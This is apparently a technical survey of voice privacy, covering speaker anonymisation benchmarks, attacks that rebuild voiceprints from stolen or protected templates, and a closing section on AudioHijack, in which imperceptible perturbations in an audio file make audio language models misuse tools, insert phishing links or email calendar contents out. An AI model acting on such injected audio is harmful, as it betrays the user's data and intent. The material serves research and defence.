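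Ning and colleagues recorded sixteen volunteers reading aloud into four microphones and four phones fitted with EchoMask. They used five speaker verifiers to compare the masked speech with ordinary recordings of the same people, and counted a similarity below 0.25 as a failed match. More than 90% of matches failed, even for women and younger speakers, whose voices EchoMask hid slightly less well. Fifty listeners rated the masked speech above 4 out of 5 on average for intelligibility, clarity and naturalness.

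These failed matches show that a masked recording no longer resembles the speaker's ordinary voice. They are weaker evidence that masking would stop an attacker who compares two masked recordings or trains a verifier on masked speech, because both sides of the comparison would then contain the distortion.

### Testing privacy with an attacker

The usual privacy test is a linking attack. The attacker has several recordings of a known person and one anonymised recording, and uses a speaker verifier to decide whether that person is speaking in it. Researchers repeat this over thousands of pairs and report the equal error rate. Unlike in a login system, a high rate is good, and at 50% the attacker does no better than chance.

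The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. An unaware attacker uses an ordinary verifier to compare the anonymised recording with Marta's ordinary speech, and may fail because the two sound different. A "semi-informed" attacker has a copy of the anonymisation system and runs Marta's known recordings through it. This attacker also anonymises speech from hundreds of other people and trains a verifier on the output to detect the traces of a speaker that survive. It is sensible to assume a semi-informed attacker for any system that an attacker can download or buy.

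Training the attacker on the anonymisation system's output makes a large difference. Schneider and colleagues' system had an equal error rate of 21.2% against an attacker who only anonymised the known recordings, and 11.4% against one who also trained on the system's output. The streaming cascade reached 44–48%, but Kacprzak and colleagues apparently trained their attacker on the output of older systems, so an attacker trained on the cascade's output might do better.

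### The third VoicePrivacy Challenge

The third VoicePrivacy Challenge took place in 2024, and 13 teams entered 36 systems. Each system had to process every recording separately and hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion. The organisers measured privacy with a semi-informed attacker, word errors with a recogniser trained on ordinary speech, and emotion with a classifier that chose between neutral, sad, angry and happy. Random guessing would identify the emotion correctly 25% of the time.

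They also supplied six baseline systems. B1 is the voice-conversion system described above, and B5 and B6 add vector quantisation. B2 uses no machine learning and shifts the resonances of the voice by a random amount. B3 transcribes speech into phonetic symbols, generates an artificial speaker embedding and randomly changes the pitch and loudness of each sound. B4 represents speech as the discrete units of a neural codec and regenerates it in another voice. B5 protected privacy best, with an equal error rate of 34%.

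The table shows some of the best trade-offs among the entries, under the organisers' labels.

| System | Design | Equal error rate | Word error rate | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| T9 | Voice conversion that preserves emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| T10-2 | Neural codec | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| T8-5 | Cascade or conversion, chosen at random | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
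| T8-1 | Cascade | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |

The cascade T8-1 almost reached 50% and kept most of the words, but it removed nearly all the emotion. It and several other systems scored close to zero on sadness. This loss may be acceptable for a voice assistant that only needs the command, but a call centre that wants to find distressed callers would need a system closer to T9.

T10-2 appears to offer the best balance, but its result is doubtful because its developers didn't anonymise the attacker's training data as the rules required. This can weaken the attacker and make the system look more private than it is.

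The averages also hide differences between groups. With one system, T17, the attacker's error rate was 34% for women and 20% for men. The tests used clean audiobook recordings in English, so they give little idea of how well the systems would work in a noisy kitchen or over a bad phone line.

### Stronger attackers

Anonymisation looked considerably weaker once other researchers competed to break it. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (2025) tested seven of these systems against new attackers, the best of which reduced the equal error rates by 25–44% relative to the original attacker. Four of the systems had previously had rates above 40%. Tomashenko and colleagues say in one place that these four systems' rates stayed above 20% under the new attacks and in another that they fell below it. A 25–44% cut from 40% would leave 22–30%, which fits the first statement better. The systems'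 ranking also changed, so a developer who had chosen one by its 2024 score might have chosen wrongly.

The 2026 challenge uses a stronger attacker. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, describes a verifier that trains on about 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech before it adapts to the system under attack. Schneider and colleagues report that, after the organisers corrected an error in their tools, B5 scored 17.05%, half its 2024 figure. Some of the fall may be because the test now includes pairs of speakers of different sexes. B2 scored 3.72%, compared with 3.41% for unprotected speech, so it offers almost no privacy against this attacker, although a listener would hear a changed voice. It also caused 9% word errors.

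Two of the 2026 baselines, both cascades for French, Spanish, English and German, show how much the way people speak identifies them. BM2 keeps the speaker's pitch, loudness and timing in altered form, while BM3 generates all three from the text. Before the correction, the average equal error rate, which is higher when speakers are harder to identify, was 11.8% for BM2 and 40.5% for BM3. But BM3 reached only 22.7% on English, and the recogniser got 22% of the words in BM3's speech wrong across the four languages, compared with 5.7% for the original speech.

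### What an average error rate hides

An anonymiser can reach an average equal error rate close to 50% and still leave some speakers recognisable. Suppose it hides nine speakers in ten perfectly and leaves the tenth fully recognisable. At a given threshold, let F be the share of impostor scores below it. The attacker misses 0.9F of the genuine matches and wrongly accepts 1 − F of the impostors. These rates are equal when F is about 0.526, giving an equal error rate of 47.4%, which is close to the ideal 50%.

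T8-5 may have a similar problem. It randomly applies either a strong cascade or a type of voice conversion that, used alone, typically had an equal error rate of no more than 10%. Recordings that go through the conversion are probably much less protected than the average of 41.3% suggests.

Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, look at the whole ranking of possible speakers instead of a yes-or-no decision. They compare each anonymised recording with reference recordings of N people, sort these by similarity and note where the true speaker appears. If the true speaker lands at position j with probability pⱼ, finding them there discloses

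dⱼ = log₂(N · pⱼ)

bits of information about identity. With 40 people, perfect anonymisation puts the true speaker first 2.5% of the time, and the disclosure is log₂(40 × 0.025) = 0 bits. If the true speaker came first half the time, it would be log₂(40 × 0.5), or about 4.3 of the 5.3 bits needed to identify one person in 40. The method can report the worst case as well as the average.

It confirms the doubts about T10-2. Even with a speaker model trained only on ordinary speech, the original speaker still ranked near the top much more often than chance would allow, although the system had scored 40.4% in the challenge. B5, T12-5 and T25-1 gave nearly flat rank distributions under the same test. For six of the seven systems, a model trained to detect rhythm, accent and speaking style ranked the true speaker first more often than a standard model did, so these systems disguise timbre better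 than they disguise those traits.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats information as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, given factors such as cost, time and available technology. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) points out that those means may include combining the speech with other information. In 2014 guidance, the EU's data-protection authorities named three risks to assess: singling out one person's record, linking records about the same person, and inferring something about them. An equal error rate is not enough to assess any of these risks. If Marta's provider replaces her voice but files the recording under her account number, the recording is still personal data.

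### Adding a location to the voice

Thiombiano and colleagues measured how much a rough location helps an attacker single out a speaker. They anonymised recordings of 22,024 volunteers with B1, then assigned each speaker an invented home area using the population pattern of Rutland, a small English county. The attacker had to find a rule, such as "sounds this similar and lives in this area", that matched exactly one speaker.

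Chance alone often achieves this. If a rule matches each of n people with probability 1/n, it matches exactly one of them with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which approaches 0.37 as n grows. The attacker has learned something from the voice only if the rate exceeds this level. The table gives the results for 12,800 speakers with one recording each.

| What the attacker knows besides the voice | Average candidates left | Chance level | Trained attacker |
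|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,800 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Smallest census area | 123 | 0.370 | 0.585 |
| Smallest census area, and that the person lives alone | 24 | 0.378 | 0.718 |

The trained attacker barely beat chance with the voice alone, so a tester would probably have called the speech safe. The same voices revealed much more once the attacker also knew the speaker's area and household size, because that left 24 people to tell apart instead of 12,800. An unaware attacker given the same details reached only 0.395.

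More speech had a similar effect. Among 3,200 speakers, the trained attacker's rate rose from 0.42 with one recording to 0.95 with 30, without any location data. Marta might give her assistant 30 commands in a day, and a provider that stores them under one account number would link them for the attacker. The locations were artificial and B1 is an old system, so the figures would differ with real locations or a newer system. Singling out a record does not name its owner, although an attacker with an address list might need little else to do so.

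### Personal traits and k-anonymity

A voice recording can help narrow down who the speaker is, even without an earlier recording to compare it with. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026) trained small classifiers to infer four traits from speaker embeddings. From a single unprotected recording, the classifiers identified the speaker's sex correctly 99% of the time, accent 64%, profession 53% and age group 76%. The age result is weak, because guessing in proportion to how common each age group is would have scored 71%.

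Audio language models can infer some of these traits without a special classifier. GPT-4o audio was poor at verifying speakers but nearly always identified their sex, and SpeakerLLM also describes apparent age and regional background. Sending Marta's speech to such a model therefore makes it possible to profile her, even if the assistant never runs a speaker check.

Anonymisation made the inferences less accurate. Classifiers trained on ordinary speech identified the speaker's sex correctly 47% of the time in speech anonymised with B3 and 53% with B5, both close to chance, but 80% with B2. An attacker who trained on anonymised speech would probably do better. Emotion differs because systems such as T9 preserve it on purpose.

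K-anonymity describes the risk that a combination of traits will identify someone. A collection is k-anonymous if every person in it shares the listed traits with at least k − 1 others. If Marta is one of five women in their thirties with the same accent and profession, k is 5 for her, and an attacker who knows only those traits has a one-in-five chance of picking her record. This guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who knows something else about her. If all five women have the same illness, an attacker can also learn that she has it without finding her record.

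Among the 72 celebrities whom Rahman and colleagues studied, 38.9% had a unique combination of the four traits. When classifiers inferred the traits from several recordings of each person, errors reduced this share to 31.9%. However, the share of people in groups of fewer than five with the same combination rose from 65.3% to 68.1%, so an attacker's errors do not reliably protect people. In some cases, trait profiles inferred from anonymised speech identified people at least as well as profiles from the original speech. The four traits allow 1,044 combinations, so many of the 72 people would be expected to have unique profiles, and the share of unique profiles would be lower in a larger population.

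A developer could make voice features k-anonymous by grouping similar speakers and replacing each person's embedding with the group's average. Everyone in a group of five would then share one embedding. The pitch curve, timing and words could still distinguish a speaker from the rest of the group, so the guarantee would apply to the embedding but not to the recording.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn, whatever else the attacker knows. In the form that suits a single speaker, a randomised process M satisfies it if, for any two possible inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

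Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Here x might be Marta's voice features and x′ somebody else's. Under the formula, no output can be much more likely for one of them than for the other. The privacy parameter ε sets the limit, and smaller values give more protection. A common method is to confine the features to a fixed range and add random noise, scaled to the largest possible difference between two speakers divided by ε. Thiombiano and colleagues cite Shamsabadi and colleagues' *Differentially private speaker anonymization* (2023) as an example of removing speaker information from acoustic features with a formal guarantee.

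Suppose an attacker thinks a recording is equally likely to come from Marta or her sister. With ε = 1, the protected features can raise the attacker's confidence in either of them to at most e/(1 + e), or 73%. With ε = 5, the limit is 99.3%, which is hardly a restriction. Users therefore learn little about their protection from a developer who advertises differential privacy without giving ε.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up. If the system protects each of Marta's 30 daily commands with ε = 0.1, the total for the day is 3, and the upper limit on the attacker's confidence is 95%, though a real attacker might learn far less. This limit covers only the features that received noise, so an attacker can still use her words or the sounds of her kitchen if the system leaves them unchanged.

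## Protecting stored voiceprints, and combining verification with anonymisation

Anonymising Marta's recordings does not protect the voiceprint that her assistant keeps to recognise her. The voiceprint must stay usable for matching, so a thief who copies the database gets a numerical description of her real voice. Template protection is meant to make a stolen copy useless.

### From a stolen voiceprint back to a voice

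A person can replace a stolen password but not their voice, and every service that verifies them by voice depends on the same one. A thief can also turn a stolen voiceprint, which is stored as numbers, back into speech, as Thebaud, Le Lan and Larcher (2024) showed in *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics*.

The experiments covered two behavioural biometrics, speech and handwritten digits. In the speech experiments, the attacker had stolen unencrypted speaker embeddings and had a voice converter trained to produce speech with a chosen embedding. When the attacker also had the encoder, the network that computes the embeddings, 99.74% of the rebuilt voices passed verification at a threshold with a 1% false acceptance rate.

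In a harder test, the attacker knew the encoder's design but could not run it, and trained a substitute on other speakers. Two such encoders arrange voices in similar patterns but with different orientations. The attacker therefore searched for a rotation that would align the stolen embeddings with the substitute's, without knowing which speaker each embedding came from. This raised the pass rate from 6.09% to 90.81%. The same method worked far less well on handwriting, where only 0.55% of the forgeries passed at the 1% threshold. The speech tests used a fairly loose threshold (NIST's limit is a hundred times stricter) and did not include a spoof detector.

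### What template protection should achieve

*IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 24745. Irreversibility means nobody can recover the biometric data from the stored template. Unlinkability means somebody with templates from two services cannot tell which ones belong to the same person. Revocability means the operator can cancel a leaked template and issue a different one from the same voice.

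Unlinkability can be a drawback for an operator. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, want an aid agency to be able to detect when one person enrols twice, which is impossible if that person's two templates look unrelated. They therefore use one key for everyone in the system.

Users also have to trust the service to protect their voiceprints. Marta, for example, cannot tell from her phone how the bank stores hers. *I'm Hearing (Different) Voices* (2022) notes that template protection is used only if the service chooses to, and that very few systems with replaceable templates had appeared for voice.

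### Rotating the voiceprint with a secret key

A simple form of keyed transformation is to rotate every embedding with a secret orthogonal matrix R, meaning one for which RᵀR is the identity matrix. At enrolment the system stores Rv instead of the voiceprint v. At login it computes the new embedding e, rotates it to Re and compares the two:

(Re) · (Rv) = eᵀRᵀRv = e · v.

A rotation also leaves the lengths of the vectors unchanged, so the cosine similarity stays the same and the operator can keep the old threshold. Suppose Marta's voiceprint is (1, 0) and a new recording gives (0.8, 0.6), for a score of 0.8. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The score is still 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

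If the template (0, 1) leaks, the operator can choose a new matrix, such as a 180-degree turn, and store (−1, 0). The old template now scores 0 against the new one. With real embeddings of several hundred entries, two independent random rotations almost always leave the old and new templates nearly at right angles to each other. Two services with different matrices therefore can't link Marta's templates by comparing them.

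However, anyone who holds R can undo the rotation by applying Rᵀ, which turns (0, 1) back into (1, 0), so the operator should store R away from the database, perhaps on Marta's phone. If each user has a separate random matrix, the stored template alone reveals nothing about the direction of the original voiceprint, because a random rotation is equally likely to turn any starting direction into the stored one.

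A single matrix for the whole database is much weaker because it rotates every voiceprint in the same way, which leaves the pattern they form intact. Thebaud and colleagues recovered an unknown rotation from such a pattern. They did not test a deliberately secret rotation, but their method would probably let a thief recover much of R without stealing it.

PolyProtect, the method that Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues study, is meant to resist reversal even when the thief has the key. It replaces each group of five embedding entries with one number,

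p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + … + c₅v₅^e₅,

where the coefficients c and exponents e form the key. If the groups do not overlap, 512 entries shrink to 103, and many different embeddings could produce the same result. Yet randomly chosen keys sometimes left face templates that a numerical solver could invert. The developers now attack each candidate key with the solver and discard it if the attack succeeds. This shows resistance to one kind of solver, and a better one might succeed where it failed.

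Vo-Hoang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *ChaRVoC*, designed a keyed template specifically for voice. Their system rounds the entries of the embedding, encodes them as a string of bits T(v), and combines this with a hash of the user's PIN, H(k). A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The stored template is

t = H(k) ⊕ T(v),

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. At login the user reads out random digits and supplies the PIN. The system checks the digits with a speech recogniser, cancels H(k) and compares the recovered bits with those of the new recording.

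The best version had an equal error rate of 2.88% on VoxCeleb1 and 11.37% on noisy recordings. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it rejected a quarter of genuine attempts on VoxCeleb1 and just over half on the noisy recordings. Converting embeddings to bits seems to reduce accuracy a lot with some encoders. With ECAPA-TDNN, the equal error rate was 11.09%, whereas the unprotected verifier has reached about 1% on the same collection. Each authentication took 3.18 seconds.

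The security argument is weaker than the paper's claim of mathematical proof suggests. The proof shows that rounding prevents anyone from recovering the *exact* embedding, but a thief who wants to clone Marta's voice needs only a close approximation, and T(v) provides one. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values, so a thief with the database could in principle try them all and look for a result that resembles a speaker embedding. If Marta uses the same PIN at two services, combining her two templates cancels the hash and leaves only the small difference between two encodings of her voice. The paper's unlinkability test used different keys, so it did not cover this case.

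### Fuzzy commitment

Password systems store only a hash of the password, but hashing raw voice bits would fail because two recordings never match exactly. Fuzzy commitment corrects the differences before comparing hashes. *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2020) describes the procedure. The system converts the embedding to a bit string b and picks a random codeword c from an error-correcting code, a set of strings chosen so that software can repair a few wrong bits. It stores z = b ⊕ c and a hash of c, then discards b and c.

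Suppose the code has only four codewords, 000000, 000111, 111000 and 111111. Marta's enrolment gives b = 101100, and the system picks c = 111000, so it stores z = b ⊕ c = 010100. At her next login, noise changes the last bit and gives b′ = 101101. The system computes b′ ⊕ z = 111001, takes a majority vote in each group of three bits and recovers 111000. The hash matches, and Marta gets in. A stranger's bits would usually differ from b in too many places for the majority vote to correct.

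Biometric bits are far from random, so z can reveal information about Marta, which it would not do if b were random and the code large. Keller and colleagues attacked commitments made from face templates by trying other people's faces until one was close enough to unlock the account. This gave them c, which they combined with z to recover the victim's bits. Neural networks then rebuilt a face image from those bits. In the simplest setting, more than 78% of the reconstructions unlocked an account at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%. On a different system, the reconstructions' success rate was still 50 to 120 times the false acceptance rate.

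The guessing step should also work on voices, although the researchers tested only faces. A thief with a stolen voiceprint file can test guesses without facing a limit on login attempts. If one stranger in 10,000 passes the verifier by chance, the thief needs about 10,000 different voices on average, which is no harder than guessing a four-digit PIN.

A newer scheme has the same exposure. *From Classification to Consistent Templates* (2026) describes a network that turns a biometric sample into an exactly repeatable code. The system combines this code with a replaceable string and stores only the hash of the result. It keeps no error-correction data derived from the biometric, which removes the z that Keller and colleagues exploited. But the replaceable string isn't secret, so a thief with the database and the network could still run other people's samples through the network and look for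 a matching hash. Combining the commitment with a keyed rotation, as *A New Biometric Template Protection using Random Orthonormal Projection and Fuzzy Commitment* (2019) proposes, would make such guesses much harder to test if the operator stored the key separately.

### Matching under encryption or between servers

Ordinary encryption protects a voiceprint on disk, but the server has to decrypt it for each comparison. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the server add and multiply numbers while they remain encrypted. *Privacy-preserving Similarity Calculation of Speaker Features Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Rahulamathavan, 2022) uses it to compute cosine similarity between speaker features.

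Cosine similarity requires dividing by the lengths of the vectors, and this encryption does not support division or square roots. Rahulamathavan replaced both with an iteration that uses only multiplication and subtraction. To find 1/√a, the server starts with a guess x and repeatedly computes

1.5x − 0.5ax³.

For a = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, the next two estimates are 0.472 and 0.498, close to the correct 0.5. The encrypted comparison took less than 1.3 seconds and increased the equal error rate by 2.8%.

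IDFace, Kim and colleagues' system, is much faster. It replaces every entry of an embedding with −1, 0 or 1, so that the server can compare encrypted templates using only additions. One server holds the encrypted database and a second holds the decryption key. Searching a million face templates took between 126 and 753 milliseconds, and the faster settings lost more accuracy. The method should also work for speaker embeddings, since it needs only vectors compared by cosine similarity.

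Another approach is to split the template between two servers. In a simplified example, an entry of 0.8 might become 5.3 on one server and −4.5 on the other, so that neither number means anything alone. The servers exchange masked intermediate results that reveal only what the protocol permits. *Flexibility Has a Price* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, SuperMBA, which stays secure even if one server deviates from the protocol. It took about 6 milliseconds per attempt on a collection of faces and voices. If the servers' operators collude, they can reassemble the template, so different organisations should run the two servers.

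SuperMBA lets users authenticate with whichever biometrics they can present, which would suit an assistant with a camera but also gives impostors more ways to be accepted. In a test with face, iris and hand, the impostor risk was 1.21% for the weakest combination alone and 4.42% when the system accepted any combination. The increase was much smaller for face and voice, and the test had too few people to establish it statistically.

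These systems compute the embedding, usually on the user's device, before the protected comparison begins. A vendor may not want to put its encoder on the device, because the encoder is valuable and a copy would help attackers design perturbations. In *Towards End-to-End Private Automatic Speaker Recognition*, Teixeira, Abad and colleagues (2022) kept both the recording and the encoder secret while computing the embedding. Without protection, computing the embedding for a three-second recording took about 0.03 seconds.

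| System | What stays hidden | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, two servers | Embedding and template | About 6 ms per attempt |
| Kim and colleagues, encrypted search | Templates in the database | 126–753 ms for a million faces |
| Rahulamathavan, encrypted comparison | Embedding and template | Under 1.3 s |
| Teixeira and colleagues, three parties | Recording and encoder | 10.9 s |
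| Teixeira and colleagues, four parties | Recording and encoder | 18.0 s |
| Teixeira and colleagues, two parties that follow the protocol | Recording and encoder | 2.3 hours |
| Teixeira and colleagues, two parties, one of which may cheat | Recording and encoder | 41 hours |

The researchers used different hardware, so small differences in the table mean little. In the two-party versions, most of the time goes into preparation that can be done before the user speaks. After that, the slower version needs about two minutes. It also exchanges almost 22 terabytes of data per recording. Protecting the comparison is therefore practical for a voice assistant, but hiding the raw voice from the encoder's owner was not practical in 2022.

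### Rebuilding a template from yes-or-no answers

Encryption hides the template, but the system still has to reveal whether an attempt succeeded. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, showed that an attacker can rebuild the template from those yes-or-no results alone. Hiding similarity scores would therefore not stop their attack, although it would block the one on speaker verifiers by Hwang and colleagues, which needed the scores.

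The attacker must be able to inject embeddings of their choice into the matching system, for example by controlling the sensor. All accepted embeddings lie inside a sphere centred on the victim's template. The attacker first finds one embedding that passes, then probes from it in many directions to locate points on the sphere's surface, and calculates the centre from those points. In two dimensions, three points on a circle are enough to find its centre. The 512-entry face embeddings in the experiment required 513 points and, on average, 10,360 attempts at a false match rate of 1% or 11,260 at 0.1%.

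The rebuilt templates were almost exact. The researchers generated face images from them, and 99–100% of these images passed when the target system used the same enrolment photo and the same encoder. Their headline figure of more than 98% is based on this case. When both the photo and the encoder were different, 33.6% to 80% passed, depending on the encoder and the threshold.

Rahimi and colleagues tested only faces and suggest other biometrics as future work. Their geometry should also work for voices because it uses nothing specific to faces. Cosine scoring would change the shape of the accepted region, but similar algebra would still find its centre. Recovering a speaker embedding with 192 entries would take only about 3,900 attempts after the first acceptance. The attacker would then need a voice converter, such as the one Thebaud and colleagues used, to turn the template into speech.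 An attacker who can only play sound to a microphone could not choose embeddings precisely enough for this method. No one has yet measured how often the rebuilt voices would pass verification.

Limiting attempts is a good defence if the operator designs the limit carefully. At NIST's false match limit of 1 in 10,000, an attacker trying strangers' embeddings has about a 0.5% chance of getting one accepted within 50 tries. But an attacker who has a clone of Marta's voice can start from an accepted embedding. If the system counts only consecutive failures, the attacker can keep resubmitting that embedding to reset the count. SuperMBA avoids this by counting every attempt in a given period, whether it succeeds, fails or is cut short.

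### Speaker identity inside an audio language model

An assistant built on an audio language model may also hold traces of Marta's identity in the model's internal data, which template protection doesn't cover.

*Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined Moshi and SALM-Duplex, two models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers trained a speaker verifier on the models' hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes while processing speech. The verifier had an equal error rate of 6.4% on Moshi, so the hidden states identified the speaker quite reliably. Every layer tested revealed the speaker's identity to a similar degree, and recognition became much easier within the first few turns of a conversation.

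SALM-Duplex normally uses a speech encoder adapted from a speech recogniser, which tends to keep the words and discard the voice. When the researchers replaced it with an encoder designed to reproduce speech faithfully as discrete tokens, speakers became easier to identify, and the equal error rate fell from 28.5% to 11.2%.

They then anonymised the speech as it arrived. The table shows each measure before and after. sBERT measures how closely the text of the replies matches the meaning of reference answers.

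| Model and encoder | Equal error rate | sBERT | Delay before first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, discrete tokens | 6.4% → 36.9% | 0.50 → 0.39 | 0.50 → 0.72 s |
| SALM-Duplex, discrete tokens | 11.2% → 41.0% | 0.45 → 0.39 | 0.44 → 0.50 s |
| SALM-Duplex, continuous vectors | 28.5% → 34.6% | 0.59 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.80 s |

Anonymisation made the speaker much harder to identify in the two models that leaked most, but made their replies somewhat worse. Kuzmin and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the leak, because stronger attackers exist. The test speech also came from audiobooks, not real conversations.

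### Why anonymised speech cannot be matched

Speaker verification depends on a difference between genuine and impostor scores, which anonymisation is meant to remove. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* describes perfect anonymisation as a complete overlap between the two sets of scores. A threshold that accepted 97% of Marta's anonymised commands would then also accept 97% of everyone else's.

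Real anonymisers fall short of this. In the first VoicePrivacy Challenge, in 2020, the main baseline raised a verifier's equal error rate from 1% to 52%, but retraining the verifier on anonymised speech brought it down to 10.7%. *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-Identification Systems* (Seo, Aulov and colleagues, 2025) found some leakage in every system tested at NIST. With the worst one, the true speaker was among the 50 most likely candidates 45% of the time. If a bank could authenticate Marta from this leftover information, a thief with the same recordings could use it to identify her. An error rate of around 10% would also be far too high for payments.

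A partial solution is to give each user a fixed voice distortion and enrol the distorted voice. The service can then recognise a user without holding their natural voice, and the user can change the distortion after a leak. However, the service can also link all of a user's recordings, so the result is closer to a pseudonym than to anonymity. *I'm Hearing (Different) Voices* describes this approach among earlier replaceable-template systems.

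### Verifying on the device and signing the result

The usual solution is to check the voice before anonymising it. *On-Device Voice Authentication with Paralinguistic Privacy* (Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. The user's device compares the speech with a locally stored voiceprint, looks for signs of impersonation and checks that the speaker is live. If the combined result is good enough, the device derives a pair of cryptographic keys and shares the public one with the service provider. It then filters out as much personal information from the speech as the user wishes and sends on the rest.

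The system verified legitimate users with 98.68% accuracy and ran in tens of milliseconds on a laptop and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Filtering raised the word error rate by about 6%. The researchers also cloned the voices of 20 people from about two minutes of speech each and played the clones to Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. Between 70% and 95% of fully cloned requests worked, depending on the command. When the researchers cloned only the wake word and used a random voice for the rest, 87.5–97.5% worked.

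In a signed version of Marta's transfer, the bank could send her phone a fresh random number. The phone would verify her natural voice, anonymise the recording, and use its private key to sign the random number, the anonymised recording and the words "speaker accepted". The bank would then check the signature with the phone's public key. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old approval, and signing the recording prevents anyone from attaching the approval to a different request.

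The bank now has to trust the phone. Malicious software that controls the signing process could approve any request, and if a cloned voice fools the local verifier, the phone will sign that result too. The signature also identifies Marta's account, so the bank can link all her commands and single her out more easily, although anonymisation still keeps recordings of her natural voice off its servers. A separate key for each service would at least prevent different companies from linking her through the key.

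Researchers have since improved parts of this arrangement, but no published successor seems to combine all of them. Kuzmin and colleagues' system comes closest to the second half by anonymising speech during a live conversation, but it neither verifies the speaker nor signs anything. SuperMBA verifies a protected embedding from the user's device but doesn't handle the spoken request. A developer could connect the two by sending the embedding to SuperMBA's servers and the anonymised speech to the assistant. The bank would then no longer rely on the phone to verify the speaker, although malicious software on the phone could still submit a false embedding.

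### What desensitisation does to malicious input

Desensitisation leaves a thief who breaks into the bank with much less material for cloning Marta's voice, though the thief may find recordings of her elsewhere. Template protection does not stop a clone at login. A secret rotation leaves every score unchanged, so a clone that passed before will still pass.

The studies of anonymisation and template protection did not send hostile commands through an anonymiser, so we can only infer how anonymisation would affect such commands. Resynthesis may destroy some adversarial perturbations. A cascade passes only text between its stages, so a perturbation aimed at a later audio language model could not reach that model as sound. But a perturbation could also target the cascade's own speech recogniser, and if it causes the recogniser to transcribe the wrong words, the synthesiser will read them out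 clearly. Vector quantisation could round away a small perturbation, or it could enlarge the change by assigning the sound to the wrong category.

An anonymiser keeps the words, so spoken instructions should survive nearly intact. Anonymisation could even make a hostile instruction harder to catch, because it may remove the difference between Marta's voice and a television's that the assistant could use to tell who is speaking. It also leaves traces of synthesis on everyone's speech, so a spoof detector placed after it might flag both Marta and the attacker. The speaker check and the spoof detector therefore both need the original sound. A privacy filter that removes names and account numbers from the transcript would not help much either, since "unlock the front door" contains no personal details to remove.

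## Malicious audio that a speaker check does not catch

A speaker check can correctly accept the enrolled user's voice while the assistant carries out somebody else's instruction. The check uses the sound to identify the speaker, while the language model uses it to determine how to respond, so an attacker can change what the model does without changing the result of the check.

### Two computations on one sound

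Let F(x) be the verifier's embedding of a recording x, and let M(x, c) be the audio language model's reply, where c is the rest of the conversation. With v as Marta's voiceprint and τ as the threshold, an attacker who adds a perturbation δ to her speech succeeds if

s(F(x + δ), v) ≥ τ and M(x + δ, c) = the attacker's chosen reply.

Both conditions can hold because developers train the two systems for nearly opposite purposes. A free-speech verifier should give the same embedding whatever Marta says and however noisy her kitchen is, whereas the language model has to respond to the words. Suppose added noise lowers Marta's similarity score from 0.80 to 0.74. She still passes a threshold of 0.60, even if the same noise makes the language model respond to her question about the weather by making a payment.

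In other attacks the malicious sound never reaches the verifier, or the sound is harmless and the fault lies in the speech recogniser.

| How the attack arrives | Does a speaker check run? | What the check receives | How researchers tested the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a file the user asks about | On the request, but normally not on the file | The user's real voice | Digitally |
| Mixed with the user's speech | Yes | The user's voice plus noise or a second voice | Digitally and through the air |
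| As a command outside human hearing | Only if the assistant checks the command as well as the wake word | A voice the attacker chose | Through the air |
| In a tampered speech recogniser | Yes | The user's real voice, unaltered | Digitally |

The researchers did not test any of these attacks against an enrolled speaker check, so the two middle columns are inferred from how such checks work.

### A file the user asks about

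If a user asks a voice assistant to summarise a recorded meeting, the speaker check covers only the request. Checking the recording against the user's voiceprint would not help, because other people are supposed to be speaking in it.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* presents AudioHijack, an attack on requests like this one. The attacker must control the file and have the model's parameters, which are public for open models. The attacker uses the parameters to compute a perturbation to the audio that makes the model produce text the attacker chose, such as a tool call, and then act on it.

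The researchers computed each perturbation against 100 requests and tested it on 100 others, because a real attacker would not know what Marta would ask. They also designed it to shift the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) from the request to the file. To hide the perturbation from listeners, they made it resemble the natural echo of a room.

AudioHijack worked on all 13 open models tested. Its average success rate was 84–94% for five kinds of misbehaviour, such as refusing the user's request or inserting a phishing link, and 79–96% for tool misuse on the three models that could use tools. SpeechGPT was the most resistant, with attacks succeeding 15–42% of the time. It represents sound with only 1,000 discrete units, which leaves an attacker few small changes to choose from. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending an email, so an attack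 meant to make it read the calendar and email the contents out succeeded only 59% of the time.

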